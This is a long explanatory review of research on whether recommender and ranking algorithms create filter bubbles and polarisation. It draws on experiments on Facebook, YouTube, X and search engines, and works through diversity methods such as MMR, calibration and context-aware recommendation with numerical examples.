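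Earlier audits of the same network, then called Twitter, found other distortions. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared its ranked feed with a chronological one and found that ranking amplified emotional posts hostile to a political out-group. Such posts can come from either political side, so the finding is more about tone than about separating users. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes a 2021 experiment by Bandy and Diakopoulos in which the ranked feed showed automated accounts more niche partisan sources and fewer sources that appealed to both parties.

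### Why reviews of the research disagree

*A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined 129 studies published up to the end of 2023 and found that whether a study reported echo chambers depended heavily on its method. Studies of homophily, people's tendency to connect with others like themselves, and computational analyses of social media data often found them. Surveys and other studies of the content people were exposed to across their wider media use tended not to.

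Terren and Borge's *Echo Chambers on Social Media* (2021) had found an even sharper split by research method among 55 studies. All the studies that found clear evidence of echo chambers used digital traces, the records people leave when they follow, share or click, while all those that found none relied on what people reported about themselves.

Surveys are less precise than records of online behaviour because people forget or misjudge what they have read. But those records usually come from a single platform, and the Reuters Institute's literature review *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation* argues that such data can't establish that anyone is in an echo chamber, which it defines as an enclosed media space that amplifies messages and protects them from rebuttal. A person might belong to a very partisan community on Twitter and still come across Sky News and a local newspaper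 on Facebook. A study of Twitter would put that person in an echo chamber, while a survey of all their news sources would not.

In a review of the research, the Reuters Institute estimates that 6% to 8% of the British public are in partisan online news echo chambers. In a 2020 survey of seven countries, only in the United States did more than 10% of people rely solely on partisan sources. The review found no support for the filter-bubble hypothesis and concluded that search engines and social media generally lead people to slightly more varied news.

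That conclusion fits the evidence on news outlets better than the evidence on feeds as a whole. The survey classified people by the news sources they used, so it could miss someone who gets their politics from TikTok creators. Ge and colleagues found that far more of the election videos their accounts received came from ordinary users than from news organisations. The Reuters Institute's review predates the TikTok audits described here, and Hartmann and colleagues name short-video platforms as a gap in the research.

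The positive findings in Hartmann and colleagues' review have a different limitation. The review uses "echo chamber" to cover filter bubbles as well, so a study that counts towards the echo chamber hypothesis may not be evidence about algorithms. If conservatives mostly follow other conservatives, a map of who follows whom will show two clusters however the platform ranks posts.

Both kinds of study can also miss people who see hardly any news. In 2021, about a quarter of British internet users said they read no online news in a typical week. That is several times the share who are in partisan echo chambers, according to the Reuters Institute.

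## Does being shown different content make people more polarised?

It can, but most of the effects researchers have measured are small. Changing the political slant of people's videos, news or Facebook posts has had little effect on their opinions or on how they feel about the other side. People became colder towards the other party when they saw hostile political posts more often, and warmer when they saw them less often. X's ranking algorithm moved some opinions to the right but didn't make people dislike the other party more.

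### What a randomised experiment adds

Surveys often find that people who read mostly like-minded news hold more polarised views. But Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, point out that people with extreme views are more likely to read such news in the first place.

Suppose a group contains equal numbers of strong partisans, who rate their dislike of the other party at 80 out of 100, and moderates, who rate it at 40. If 80% of the partisans and 20% of the moderates use a one-sided feed, its users average 72 and everyone else averages 48. This 24-point gap would exist even if the feed had no effect on anyone.

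In a randomised experiment, researchers assign each person a feed at random. With enough people, both groups contain about the same mix of partisans and moderates, so their average polarisation would be about the same if the feed had no effect. If the averages differ by more than chance can explain, the feed must be the cause.

A randomised experiment can still be unrealistic. If researchers make everyone watch a partisan video, they measure its effect partly on people who would never have chosen it. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore randomised the recommendations in their main experiments and let people choose what to watch.

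### The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram

Before 2025, the best-known evidence came from experiments that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, ran with outside academics around the 2020 US election. Nyhan and colleagues studied 23,377 Facebook users from 24 September to 23 December. For the treatment group, Facebook lowered the ranking of posts from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics. These posts made up 36.2% of what this group saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group.

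The change had no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including affective polarisation and ideological extremity. The results were precise enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. (The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread.)

However, users got only slightly more posts from the other side, because most of the replacements came from sources without a clear leaning. Political content also made up only about 7% of what the median American user saw on Facebook. Cutting like-minded posts by a third would therefore remove only about a dozen like-minded political posts from every thousand posts a typical user saw.

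Another of the experiments, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), replaced the ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones. People spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. According to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*, neither this change nor a reduction in reshared posts altered political attitudes.

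Ludwig, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Putting ‘filter bubble’ effects to the test*, argue that the chronological experiment can't refute the filter-bubble thesis, because it changed several things at once. A more varied feed might have reduced polarisation while additional hate speech and untrustworthy news increased it. The point about hate speech is doubtful, since uncivil content decreased on Facebook. But untrustworthy content did increase, so the opposing effects could have cancelled out.

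Meta's involvement has also drawn criticism. Nyhan and colleagues describe an agreement under which the company could not block publication, and the academics took no payment and had the final say over the analysis.

### Slanted video recommendations

Liu and colleagues built a site that looked like YouTube and used real YouTube videos and recommendations. They recruited 8,883 Americans for four experiments, which began between June 2021 and May 2024. In the first three, each participant watched an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose what to watch next from four recommendations, up to four times. Some participants always got three videos that took the same side as the one they had just watched and one that took the other side. The rest got two of each.

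Participants spent an average of 23 minutes on the site. They answered questions about the policy a week beforehand and immediately afterwards, and the researchers combined the answers into a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

Slanted recommendations made almost no difference to these scores. The only significant effects came from the third experiment, on the minimum wage. Conservatives moved 0.03 to the right, and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05 to the right. The researchers found no consistent effect on affective polarisation.

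The recommendations slightly changed what people watched. The share of liberal videos people chose was 6 percentage points higher among liberals with slanted recommendations than among liberals with balanced ones, and 12 points lower among conservatives with slanted recommendations than among conservatives with balanced ones. Over four choices, that is a difference of about a quarter of a video for liberals and half a video for conservatives. So small a change in viewing is unlikely to have transformed anyone's politics, but it also shows that people given a more one-sided list still picked much the same mix of videos.

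The fourth experiment tested a stronger treatment by assigning 1,032 people a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage that either stayed equally partisan or became more extreme. The increase in extremity had no detectable effect on opinions. Moderates ended up with modestly different views depending on whether their videos were liberal or conservative, so the questions could detect a change in opinion.

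Liu and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule out effects from months or years of viewing, or effects on a small group of susceptible people. Their experiments based recommendations on the last video watched, not on a user's longer history, so they don't test the kind of personalisation that Haroon and colleagues found on YouTube.

### Slanted news recommendations

Ludwig and colleagues created a much larger difference in what people read. In 2022 they gave news articles about migration, with the publishers' names removed, to 1,786 people in Germany and 1,306 in the United States. Five times in a row, participants chose one article from a list of six and read it.

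One recommender system offered articles that people with similar politics had rated highly in an earlier survey, as well as articles similar to the participant's previous choices. A control group got random articles. Left-wing Americans using the recommender read an average of 4.5 articles out of five that had appealed to their own political group, compared with 1.2 in the control group.

Afterwards, participants rated their agreement with 12 statements about immigration and refugees. In both countries, political moderates who had used the one-sided recommender held more extreme opinions than those who had read random articles. The researchers' figures imply an increase of about 0.2 standard deviations for someone at the political centre.

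The researchers found no such effect among people with more extreme politics. They suggest that these people were already too polarised to move further, or that one-sided news was a bigger change for moderates, who usually read a more balanced mix. But the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant in either country, so it could be due to chance.

The one-sided recommender had no effect on affective polarisation in either country. A balanced version reduced it among German moderates but increased it among Germans with extreme views.

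The experiment therefore offers some support for the filter-bubble thesis, at least for opinions on one contentious subject, measured immediately after participants read five articles. It can't show whether the effect would last or build up with daily use.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users of X to either its ranked "For You" feed or its chronological "Following" feed. The experiment lasted about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people completed it. The researchers worked without X's help and paid participants to stay on their assigned feed. About 85% said they used that feed always or most of the time.

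Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching in each direction. Among the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, they compared those who switched to the ranked feed with those who didn't. Among the 3,759 who had been using the ranked feed, they compared those who switched it off with those who kept it.

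| Outcome | Effect of switching on | Effect of switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Gave priority to issues that matter to Republicans | +4.7 points | +0.9 points |
| Considered the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 points |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 points | +0.2 points |

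All the effects of switching on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching off were. Switching on moved people 0.12 standard deviations to the right on a scale combining all the questions about policies and current events. A combined measure of partisanship and affective polarisation changed by less than 0.01 standard deviations in both experiments.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed more posts from political activists and far fewer from news organisations. It increased the share of conservative posts by 2.9 percentage points and the share of liberal posts by 1.0. Some people who switched to the algorithm then followed conservative activists it had shown them.

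If the algorithm shows someone an activist's posts and the person follows the activist, those posts will still appear after the person switches to the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off therefore doesn't undo its influence on which accounts people follow. Gauthier and colleagues argue that this helps to explain why Meta's chronological feeds had no effect on attitudes in 2020, since the participants already followed accounts that the algorithm had promoted.

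This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that opinions changed. The researchers knew which accounts people followed for only 556 of those who started on the chronological feed, and an increase of 3.7 percentage points in that group is about ten people. No one in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again, so the researchers had to use two different groups of users to infer that the effect would last.

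People who had chosen the chronological feed may also respond differently to an algorithm. They were older and better educated on average, and used X more for serious news. Adjusting for such differences didn't change the results, but the researchers acknowledge that they could not measure personality.

The explanation that people kept following the same accounts also fits only some of the Meta experiments. When Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content, Facebook showed people fewer posts from the friends, pages and groups they had already chosen. If those accounts were keeping attitudes in place, this should have had some effect. Perhaps a one-third reduction was too small, but the explanation can't by itself account for the lack of change.

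### Moving right is not the same as moving apart

As with exposure, an algorithm that moves everyone's opinions equally to the right leaves the two sides as far apart as before. If it moves only Republicans, the gap grows, and something like this may have happened on X. Gauthier and colleagues found that Republicans and independents accounted for most of the change in opinions, while Democrats' views stayed largely the same, but they had too few participants to test this difference reliably. They found no change in polarisation, but they measured party loyalty and feelings about the parties, not the distance between the parties' positions on issues, so ideological polarisation could still have increased.

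Even so, this would not be the process Pariser described. The algorithm showed both Democrats and Republicans political posts of which a larger share were conservative, so it was not simply giving each side more of its own views.

### Hostile posts

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested the effect of hostility instead, in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; final version in *Science*, 2025). During the 2024 US election campaign, 1,256 X users installed a browser extension that rearranged their feeds as they loaded. The extension left the feeds unchanged for the first three days of the ten-day experiment.

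An AI model checked each political post for eight features, such as dislike of the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The researchers treated a post as hostile if it had at least four of them. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts down the feed for the treatment group. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts that agreed with the user's politics. Control groups saw their normal feeds.

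Participants rated their feelings towards supporters of the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). After a week, those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1). Those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder than theirs (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.8). The researchers say each change is equivalent to about three years of the long-term trend in American attitudes.

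The lower ends of both intervals are close to zero, so the true effects could be tiny. But the two experiments used separate groups and found changes in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted, so chance is a less likely explanation. Most participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they probably weren't giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern Global News that the team removed nothing from people's feeds.

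Hostility may not have been the only thing that changed. About a third of the political posts people saw before the experiment were hostile, so pushing nearly all of those down may also have reduced the amount of politics in the feed. The added posts agreed with the user's politics, so people who were shown them saw more of their own side as well as more hostility. To isolate the effect of tone, the researchers would have needed another group in which they moved polite but equally partisan posts.

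The size of the effects is also puzzling. Exposure to hostile posts fell by 91% in one experiment and rose by only 23% in the other, yet feelings changed by about the same amount. If each hostile post had the same influence, the reduction should have had roughly four times the effect. The confidence intervals are wide enough to allow a fourfold difference, but it is also possible that hostile posts from one's own side are particularly influential.

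The sample was unusually political. The researchers recruited only people whose feeds were at least 5% political content, and the average was 32%. The computer scientist Daniel Gayo Avello noted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation* that the study also excluded people who use X only through its app. He added that it is unclear how long the effects last or whether they influence voting.

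### Biased search rankings

Laboratory experiments on search have found much larger effects. In 2015, Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson reported that biased rankings could change the preferences of undecided voters, by up to 80% in some demographic groups. They called this the search engine manipulation effect.

Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, repeated the experiment on other topics. In March 2016 they recruited 378 Americans who said they had no strong beliefs about artificial intelligence. Participants read short arguments for and against it, then spent up to 15 minutes using an imitation search engine with 30 real web pages. One group saw the pages ranked from most to least favourable, another saw them in the opposite order, and a control group saw favourable and unfavourable pages alternating.

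In the two groups with biased rankings, the number of people who agreed with the favoured side rose from 124 to 155, which Epstein and Li report as a 25% increase. As a share of the 246 people in those groups, agreement rose from 50% to 63%, or about 13 percentage points. Calculated the same way as the 25% figure, the increases were 31% for opinions about fracking and 18% for opinions about whether people are born gay. The three experiments had 1,137 participants in total.

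Everyone could open the same 30 pages, so the order alone changed people's opinions. The basic effect also seems repeatable. Epstein and Li cite 15 works as full or partial replications, although Epstein's own group produced more than half of them.

The experiments show what an extremely biased ranking could do to people who haven't made up their minds, but not that real search engines have this effect. The imitation engine placed the most one-sided pages first and the opposing ones last, whereas Robertson, Green and colleagues found only small differences in the slant of news that Google showed to strong Democrats and strong Republicans. The participants had also agreed to research a subject that didn't matter much to them, and they answered the questions as soon as they finished.

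This work is also difficult to use as evidence for filter bubbles, because a filter bubble favours what a person already believes and these participants were chosen for having no strong beliefs. If a search engine ranked results with the same bias for everyone, undecided people might all move in the same direction, which would manipulate them without dividing them.

The difference in participants may also explain why the effect of videos varied so much between experiments. In *The Video Manipulation Effect (VME)*, biased ordering of YouTube videos increased support for the favoured candidate in an Australian election by 51.5%. Liu and colleagues found hardly any effect, but they asked about gun control and the minimum wage, on which many Americans already have opinions. They also changed the recommendations only slightly.

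### Are the effects small, slow or dependent on tone?

The findings on Facebook and X may conflict less than they appear to, even though one team reported no effect and the other a significant one, because the effects could be real but small. For example, if people's ratings of the other party have a standard deviation of 20 degrees, a two-degree change is 0.1 standard deviations. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, so they could easily have missed a change of 0.1.

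Alternatively, the effects may be real but develop too slowly for experiments to detect. None of these experiments changed what people saw for more than about three months, while many people have used ranked feeds for over a decade. In *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, the shift in voting preferences grew from 14.3% after one set of biased search results to 22.6% after three. But the last two sets together added less than the first, so this result gives no reason to expect steady growth over years.

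Longer experiments did not consistently find larger effects. Liu and colleagues found almost no effect after 23 minutes, Piccardi and colleagues found a modest one after a week, and Nyhan and colleagues found none after three months. The comparison is rough because these experiments changed different things. The idea that effects build slowly is also hard to disprove, because its supporters can always say an experiment was too short.

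The best evidence for this is that switching X's algorithm off did not reverse opinions. Gauthier and colleagues also cite a 2018 experiment in which giving up Facebook reduced people's political polarisation. Leaving a platform removes the accounts a person follows as well as the ranking, so it may reveal effects that switching to a chronological feed can't. But it also removes arguments with strangers, posts from relatives and everything else on the site, so the experiment can't show that the algorithm was responsible.

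The third explanation is that tone matters more than slant. Walter Quattrociocchi told Science Media Centre Spain that changing people's ideological exposure often has little effect, whereas changing their exposure to animosity has a measurable one. A reasoned article and an insult from the other side probably have different effects even though they share a slant, which would help explain why experiments that show people more of the other side have had contradictory results. Ludwig and colleagues cite one in which exposure to opposing news reduced hostility, while *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) cites another in which opposing views increased it.

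However, tone doesn't fully explain whether recommendations polarise people. In *Divided by the Algorithm?*, Ludwig, Grote and colleagues varied the sentiment of recommended news for 750 people and found only limited effects on polarisation. The results from X are even harder to explain by tone. Gauthier and colleagues found no change in affective polarisation when the algorithm was switched on for seven weeks, although Milli and colleagues had found that the platform's ranking amplified posts hostile to the other political side. If such posts make people colder towards that side, affective polarisation should have increased.

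The algorithm may have added fewer hostile posts than Piccardi and colleagues did, or diluted them with the extra entertainment it showed. The effect may also fade as people get used to what they see. Piccardi and colleagues measured attitudes within a day of the experiment's end, and by then they could no longer detect the changes in anger and sadness that people had reported while scrolling.

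## Can re-ranking and context-aware methods widen what people see?

Re-ranking and context-aware methods can widen what people see, and a moderate amount of extra variety often reduces accuracy only slightly. But most of these methods vary the topics, genres or formats people see, and they add opposing political views only if designers build them to do so. The experiments on feeds and videos suggest that adding such views may do little to reduce polarisation. A wider selection could still show people important news that they would otherwise miss.

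Many of these methods work by re-ranking. An ordinary search engine or recommender system scores the candidates, and a further step reorders them to serve another goal, so engineers don't have to rebuild the system. However, re-ranking can only use the candidates it receives, often the 100 with the highest scores. If all 100 take the same side of an issue, re-ranking can't add results from the other side.

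### Removing repetition

If a news report fits a query well, near-copies of it will fit almost as well, so ranking by relevance alone can fill a page with repetition. Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, proposed maximal marginal relevance (MMR) as a solution. MMR builds the list one item at a time, always adding the candidate with the highest value of

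λ × Sim₁(*D*ᵢ, *Q*) − (1 − λ) × max Sim₂(*D*ᵢ, *D*ⱼ)

*D*ᵢ is a candidate not yet on the list, and *Q* is the query or a profile of the user. Sim₁ measures how relevant the candidate is to *Q*. *D*ⱼ is each item already on the list, and Sim₂ measures how similar the candidate is to that item. Only the greatest of these similarities counts, so a copy of one earlier item gets the full penalty even if it is unlike all the others. The weight λ (lambda) runs from 0, where only dissimilarity counts, to 1, where the result is an ordinary relevance ranking.

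Suppose someone searches for "rent control" and λ is 0.7. Article A, a news agency's report on a new bill, has a relevance of 0.90. Article B, a newspaper's lightly edited version of that report, has 0.85. Article C, an analysis of what happened to rents in another city, has 0.70. The similarity between A and B is 0.90, and between A and C it is 0.20.

A comes first, because the list is still empty and nothing incurs a penalty. The scores for second place are:

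- B: 0.7 × 0.85 − 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.325
- C: 0.7 × 0.70 − 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.430

C therefore takes second place, although B is more relevant. B would keep it only if λ were above about 0.82.

This makes the page more informative, but not necessarily more balanced. If all three articles favoured rent control, the new order would be just as one-sided as the old one. The effect depends on what Sim₂ measures. *Operationalizing Framing to Support Multiperspective Recommendations of Opinion Pieces* (2021) kept the MMR approach but measured how differently articles framed an issue, so that the re-ranking favoured a range of viewpoints.

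### Restoring a person's smaller interests

In *Calibrated Recommendations*, Netflix researcher Steck (2018) imagined a user who had watched 70 romance films and 30 action films. A system designed only to predict what the user will watch next may recommend ten romances and no action films.

In the film data Steck used, the most popular film in a genre was about 2.1 times as likely to be played as the tenth. A user who chooses romances 70% of the time and action films 30% of the time is 2.33 times as likely to choose a romance as an action film. If the top film in each genre has the same share of its genre's plays, this user is about 1.1 times as likely to choose the tenth romance as the most popular action film. A top-ten list ranked by likelihood therefore contains only romances.

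A calibrated list matches the proportions in the user's history, which here means seven romances and three action films. Steck's method looks for the list with the highest value of

(1 − λ) × total relevance − λ × divergence

where divergence is the sum, over all genres, of *p* × ln(*p*/*q*). For each genre, *p* is its share of the user's history and *q* is its share of the list. Steck mixes 1% of *p* into *q* so that a missing genre produces a large penalty rather than an infinite one. Here a higher λ gives less weight to relevance, the reverse of its role in MMR.

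In the table, the ten best romances have an invented total relevance of 8.00. Replacing them one by one with action films lowers the total by 0.02, then 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08.

| Romance/action | Total relevance | Divergence | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10/0 | 8.00 | 1.134 | 3.433 | −0.221 |
| 9/1 | 7.98 | 0.149 | 3.915 | 0.664 |
| 8/2 | 7.94 | 0.028 | 3.956 | 0.769 |
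| 7/3 | 7.88 | 0 | 3.940 | 0.788 |
| 6/4 | 7.80 | 0.021 | 3.889 | 0.761 |

The 7/3 list scores highest when λ is 0.9, but the 8/2 list scores highest when λ is 0.5, because the third action film then loses more in relevance than it gains in calibration. Most of the improvement comes from adding a single action film, since this measure penalises a missing interest much more than one that is slightly under-represented. In practice there are too many possible lists to check, so Steck's method adds one film at a time, as MMR does.

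### Calibration keeps the balance it finds

If the categories are political leanings instead of film genres, a reader whose history is 90% left-leaning gets nine left-leaning articles and one right-leaning one. A reader with an entirely left-leaning history gets ten left-leaning articles, and the list counts as perfectly calibrated. In *Calibrated Recommendations*, a survey of the method, Corrêa da Silva and Jannach (2025) note that calibration can even reduce diversity for someone with a single interest.

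Steck acknowledged that calibrated recommendations could keep people in a filter bubble, and suggested mixing the user's history with a broader target. If the target is an even political split with a weight of 20%, a reader whose history is entirely left-leaning gets one right-leaning article in ten. Someone has to choose the weight and the target, because the reader's history can't determine how much of the other side they should see.

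The history may also be a poor guide to what the person likes. The reader described earlier only slightly prefers outlet A to outlet B. If a site starts with an even mix of the two, then matches each month's mix to the reader's clicks from the previous month, A's share of the clicks will rise from 55% in the first month to 88% in the tenth, although the reader's taste hasn't changed.

Calibration can also give too much weight to old records. Lin (2024) describes someone who read spy thrillers for seven years, then moved on to historical novels and finally to science fiction. A list calibrated to all ten years of reading would still contain many thrillers, which may no longer interest this reader.

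### How much accuracy does this cost?

Steck tested calibration on about ten million film plays by 140,000 users of the MovieLens site. He hid 1% of the plays and measured recall, the share of hidden films that appeared in each recommended list.

| Weight on calibration (λ) | Recall, top 10 | Divergence, top 10 | Recall, top 50 | Divergence, top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.9% | 0.677 | 46.4% | 0.185 |
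| 0.5 | 19.9% | 0.274 | 46.4% | 0.141 |
| 0.8 | 17.0% | 0.128 | 46.3% | 0.092 |
| 0.99 | 9.0% | 0.054 | 41.7% | 0.009 |

At λ = 0.5, divergence in the top ten fell by 60%, while recall fell by only about 5% of its original value. At λ = 0.99, recall in the top ten fell by more than half. Recall fell much less in the top 50, where there is more room for minor interests. Steck therefore suggested keeping the first few recommendations close to the original ranking and giving calibration more weight further down. This would protect accuracy, but people who look only at the top of the list would see little of the added variety.

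Part of the accuracy lost by diversifying recommendations may come from how researchers define accuracy. Recall counts every correct prediction, as if the user might watch all ten films. *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (2023) considers someone who will watch only one. There is a 0.7 probability that this person wants a romance and a 0.3 probability that they want an action film, and they will pick the best film of the kind they want.

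Under the paper's assumptions about film quality, the *n*th film of a genre adds 1/*n* as much value as the first. A tenth romance adds 0.7/10 = 0.07, while a first action film adds 0.3. The seventh romance and the third action film each add 0.1, and an eighth romance or fourth action film would add less. The best list of ten therefore has seven romances and three action films, even without a penalty for divergence. If people usually choose one item from a list, a more varied list can serve them better even when it scores worse on recall.

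Of the 53 papers on calibration that Corrêa da Silva and Jannach reviewed, 88% tested it only on stored data, so it is hard to tell which definition better reflects real use. Just one paper reported a test on a live service, where calibrating for popularity did not reduce clicks. Almost all the papers used film data. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach warn that in news, calibration might push down major stories because they don't match a person's past reading.

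### Adding the situation to the prediction

Calibration treats a person's interests as fixed, but the same person may want different things at work and at home. Context-aware recommender systems take this into account. Adomavicius, Mobasher and colleagues (2011), in *Context-Aware Recommender Systems*, describe an ordinary system as one that estimates the function

*R*: Users × Items → Ratings

which gives a predicted rating for each pair of user and item. A context-aware system estimates

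*R*: Users × Items × Contexts → Ratings

so the same user can have several predicted ratings for the same item. The context might be the time, the place, the user's companions, their task or their mood. The system can ask the user for it, read it from a phone's sensors or infer it from behaviour.

Engineers can add context at three points. In pre-filtering, the system selects data before scoring, for example by using only Saturday ratings to recommend a film for a Saturday. In post-filtering, it scores everything, then removes or moves down items that don't suit the situation. In contextual modelling, the scoring formula includes the context alongside the user and the item.

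Pre-filtering can leave too little data. Few people will have rated films they saw in a cinema, on a Saturday, with a girlfriend, so the system may have to use a broader category such as weekends. The results of post-filtering depend on how strictly the system applies it. Adomavicius and colleagues cite a comparison using several shopping datasets in which lowering the scores of unsuitable items worked best, exact pre-filtering came second, and removing unsuitable items came last.

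### "Quick update" and "research for a vote"

Suppose a news app lets users choose between "quick update" and "research for a vote". One user has mostly read a left-leaning outlet, so the app predicts high ratings for that outlet's articles. It then multiplies each predicted rating by a score for how well the article fits the task the user chose. This is a form of post-filtering.

| Item | Predicted rating | Fit, quick update | Fit, research | Score, quick update | Score, research |
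|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-minute bulletin from the usual outlet | 4.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.05 | 0.90 |
| Column from the usual outlet backing its candidate | 4.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.68 | 1.68 |
| Guide to every candidate's policies | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 2.70 |
| Long interview with the right-leaning candidate | 2.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 1.92 |

If the app shows two items, the user gets the bulletin and the column when looking for a quick update, but the guide and the interview when doing research. The reading history and predicted ratings are the same in both cases. Context has weakened the influence of history enough for an opposing view to reach the top two.

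This works only because the fit scores reflect what is useful for the task. If the app learned the scores from this user's own behaviour, they might instead reflect a habit of reading mostly friendly columns before elections. With a fit of 0.9 for the column and 0.1 for the interview, the column would score 3.78 and come first, while the interview would score 0.24 and come last. Using context would then strengthen the user's habit just before an election, when a wider view might matter most.

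### When context narrows the results

Location can have a similar effect. If an app pre-filters by district, and most people there read left-leaning outlets, its recommendations will mostly reinforce that habit. In the US election audit described earlier, Google's results similarly followed the politics of the city.

Mood is harder to observe, so a system may have to estimate it. Adomavicius and colleagues describe a music recommender that used temperature, noise, weather and time of day to infer whether the listener was depressed, content, exuberant or anxious, then chose songs to match. A news app that worked this way might classify someone as anxious and hide reports about a war. If the estimate was wrong, the user would have no obvious way of knowing what was missing.

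A strict filter can also create a feedback loop within one context. Adomavicius and colleagues give the example of a person who watches only comedies at weekends, so the system removes everything else from the weekend list. The person then has little chance to choose a drama on a Saturday, so their weekend viewing history will keep supporting the filter.

Designers of context-aware systems don't necessarily aim for variety. According to Mateos and Bellogín's *A Systematic Literature Review of Recent Advances on Context-Aware Recommender Systems*, the purpose of adding context is to identify users' preferences more accurately.

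### Spotify's changing mix

Spotify has combined calibration with context on its home page, which arranges music and podcasts in rows. *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (Feijer, Abdollahpouri et al., 2025) describes a system that chooses the target mix for each visit instead of copying it from the user's history. A contextual bandit is a program that learns which options suit which situations by trying them and observing the results. Here the options are mixes of music and podcasts, and the program counts a success whenever the user plays something from the page. After choosing a mix, the system builds the page using Steck's formula.

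In tests on stored data, the first row was 7.2% more likely to match the type of content the user played than with calibration to the previous 90 days. For podcasts, the improvement was 25.6%. In a live test against the same 90-day method, podcast recommendations led to plays 36.6% more often, and total listening time rose by 1.28%. Spotify has used the system since March 2025.

More variety therefore doesn't always reduce accuracy, at least when the alternative is a fixed mix that ignores the time of day. But this measure of accuracy is coarse, because a music row counts as correct if the user plays any music. The system also varies format rather than viewpoint, so a listener could get more podcasts that all share the same politics.

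The system's inputs include demographic data and country as well as device and time, so it may partly predict what similar users do rather than what this user wants at the moment. It also tries a different mix only 1.5% of the time, and the version that worked better stayed close to the user's historical mix, because more distant mixes led to fewer plays.

### What a review of 34 papers counted

Areeb, Nadeem and colleagues (2023), in *Filter Bubbles in Recommender Systems*, reviewed 34 papers and confidently concluded that filter bubbles exist in recommender systems. Their table supports this less strongly, as it lists four papers that found a filter bubble by experiment, two that looked for one and found none, and 27 that assumed one existed, usually to propose a solution. The table covers only 33 of the 34 papers, while the counts in the text add up to 36.

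The four positive experiments used data from online shopping, web television and films, so they provide little evidence about whether people see opposing political views. One of the two negative studies found that users of a music service bought more similar music after following its recommendations.

Areeb and colleagues name three main causes. Algorithmic bias comes from how engineers design a system, for example when they train it only to predict clicks. Data bias comes from the feedback loop described earlier, because users can click only on what the system shows them. Cognitive bias comes from users, for example through selective exposure.

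The most common remedies in the review were re-ranking and changing the recommender's core model to account for diversity. Other papers proposed explaining recommendations to users or drawing on outside information, such as what people were discussing on Twitter. The review notes that re-ranking adds computing time, and that critics say one re-ranking method, maximal marginal relevance (MMR), gives up relevance for diversity. It also found that few researchers had put their methods into working services.

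These remedies don't address all three causes equally. Re-ranking can correct a biased system's list, but it doesn't correct the click record or stop people from choosing items they agree with.

### Diverse in what way?

Researchers disagree about what a diverse list should contain. Areeb and colleagues describe measures based on how different the items are, how many sources they come from, how much the list changes over time, and how much variety each user wants. The choice of measure matters because a list can do well on one and badly on another, as these sets of four articles show.

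| Four articles | Topics | Outlets | Positions on rent control |
|---|---|---|---|
| One newspaper's pieces on rent control, crime, health and sport | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Four newspapers' editorials in favour of rent control | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| One newspaper's debate page, with two writers for rent control and two against | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Only the debate page gives the reader both sides, yet it would score lowest on a measure that counted topics and outlets. Those are popular things to count partly because they are easier to identify than viewpoints. In Damião and colleagues' audit, human raters and an AI model often disagreed about which side an article favoured, which suggests that defining an "opposite" recommendation in news is not as simple as Areeb and colleagues think.

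Another approach starts from what diversity is supposed to do for democracy. If the aim is to help people follow their own interests, calibration may be enough. If the aim is for voters to hear the best case against their own position, the debate page is a better model. If the aim is to give neglected groups a hearing, even an evenly split debate between four politicians could fail, because it would include no tenants. No formula can determine which aim is right, but each would require a different measure of diversity.

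Researchers also disagree about whether everyone should get the same minimum level of variety. Some methods infer from people's history how much variety they want. Logé (2025), in *Looking for Fairness in Recommender Systems*, objects that these methods miss the people most likely to be in a filter bubble, whose histories show little interest in anything outside it. She proposes a minimum for each user instead of an average across all users, which could be high even if some people's lists had almost no variety.

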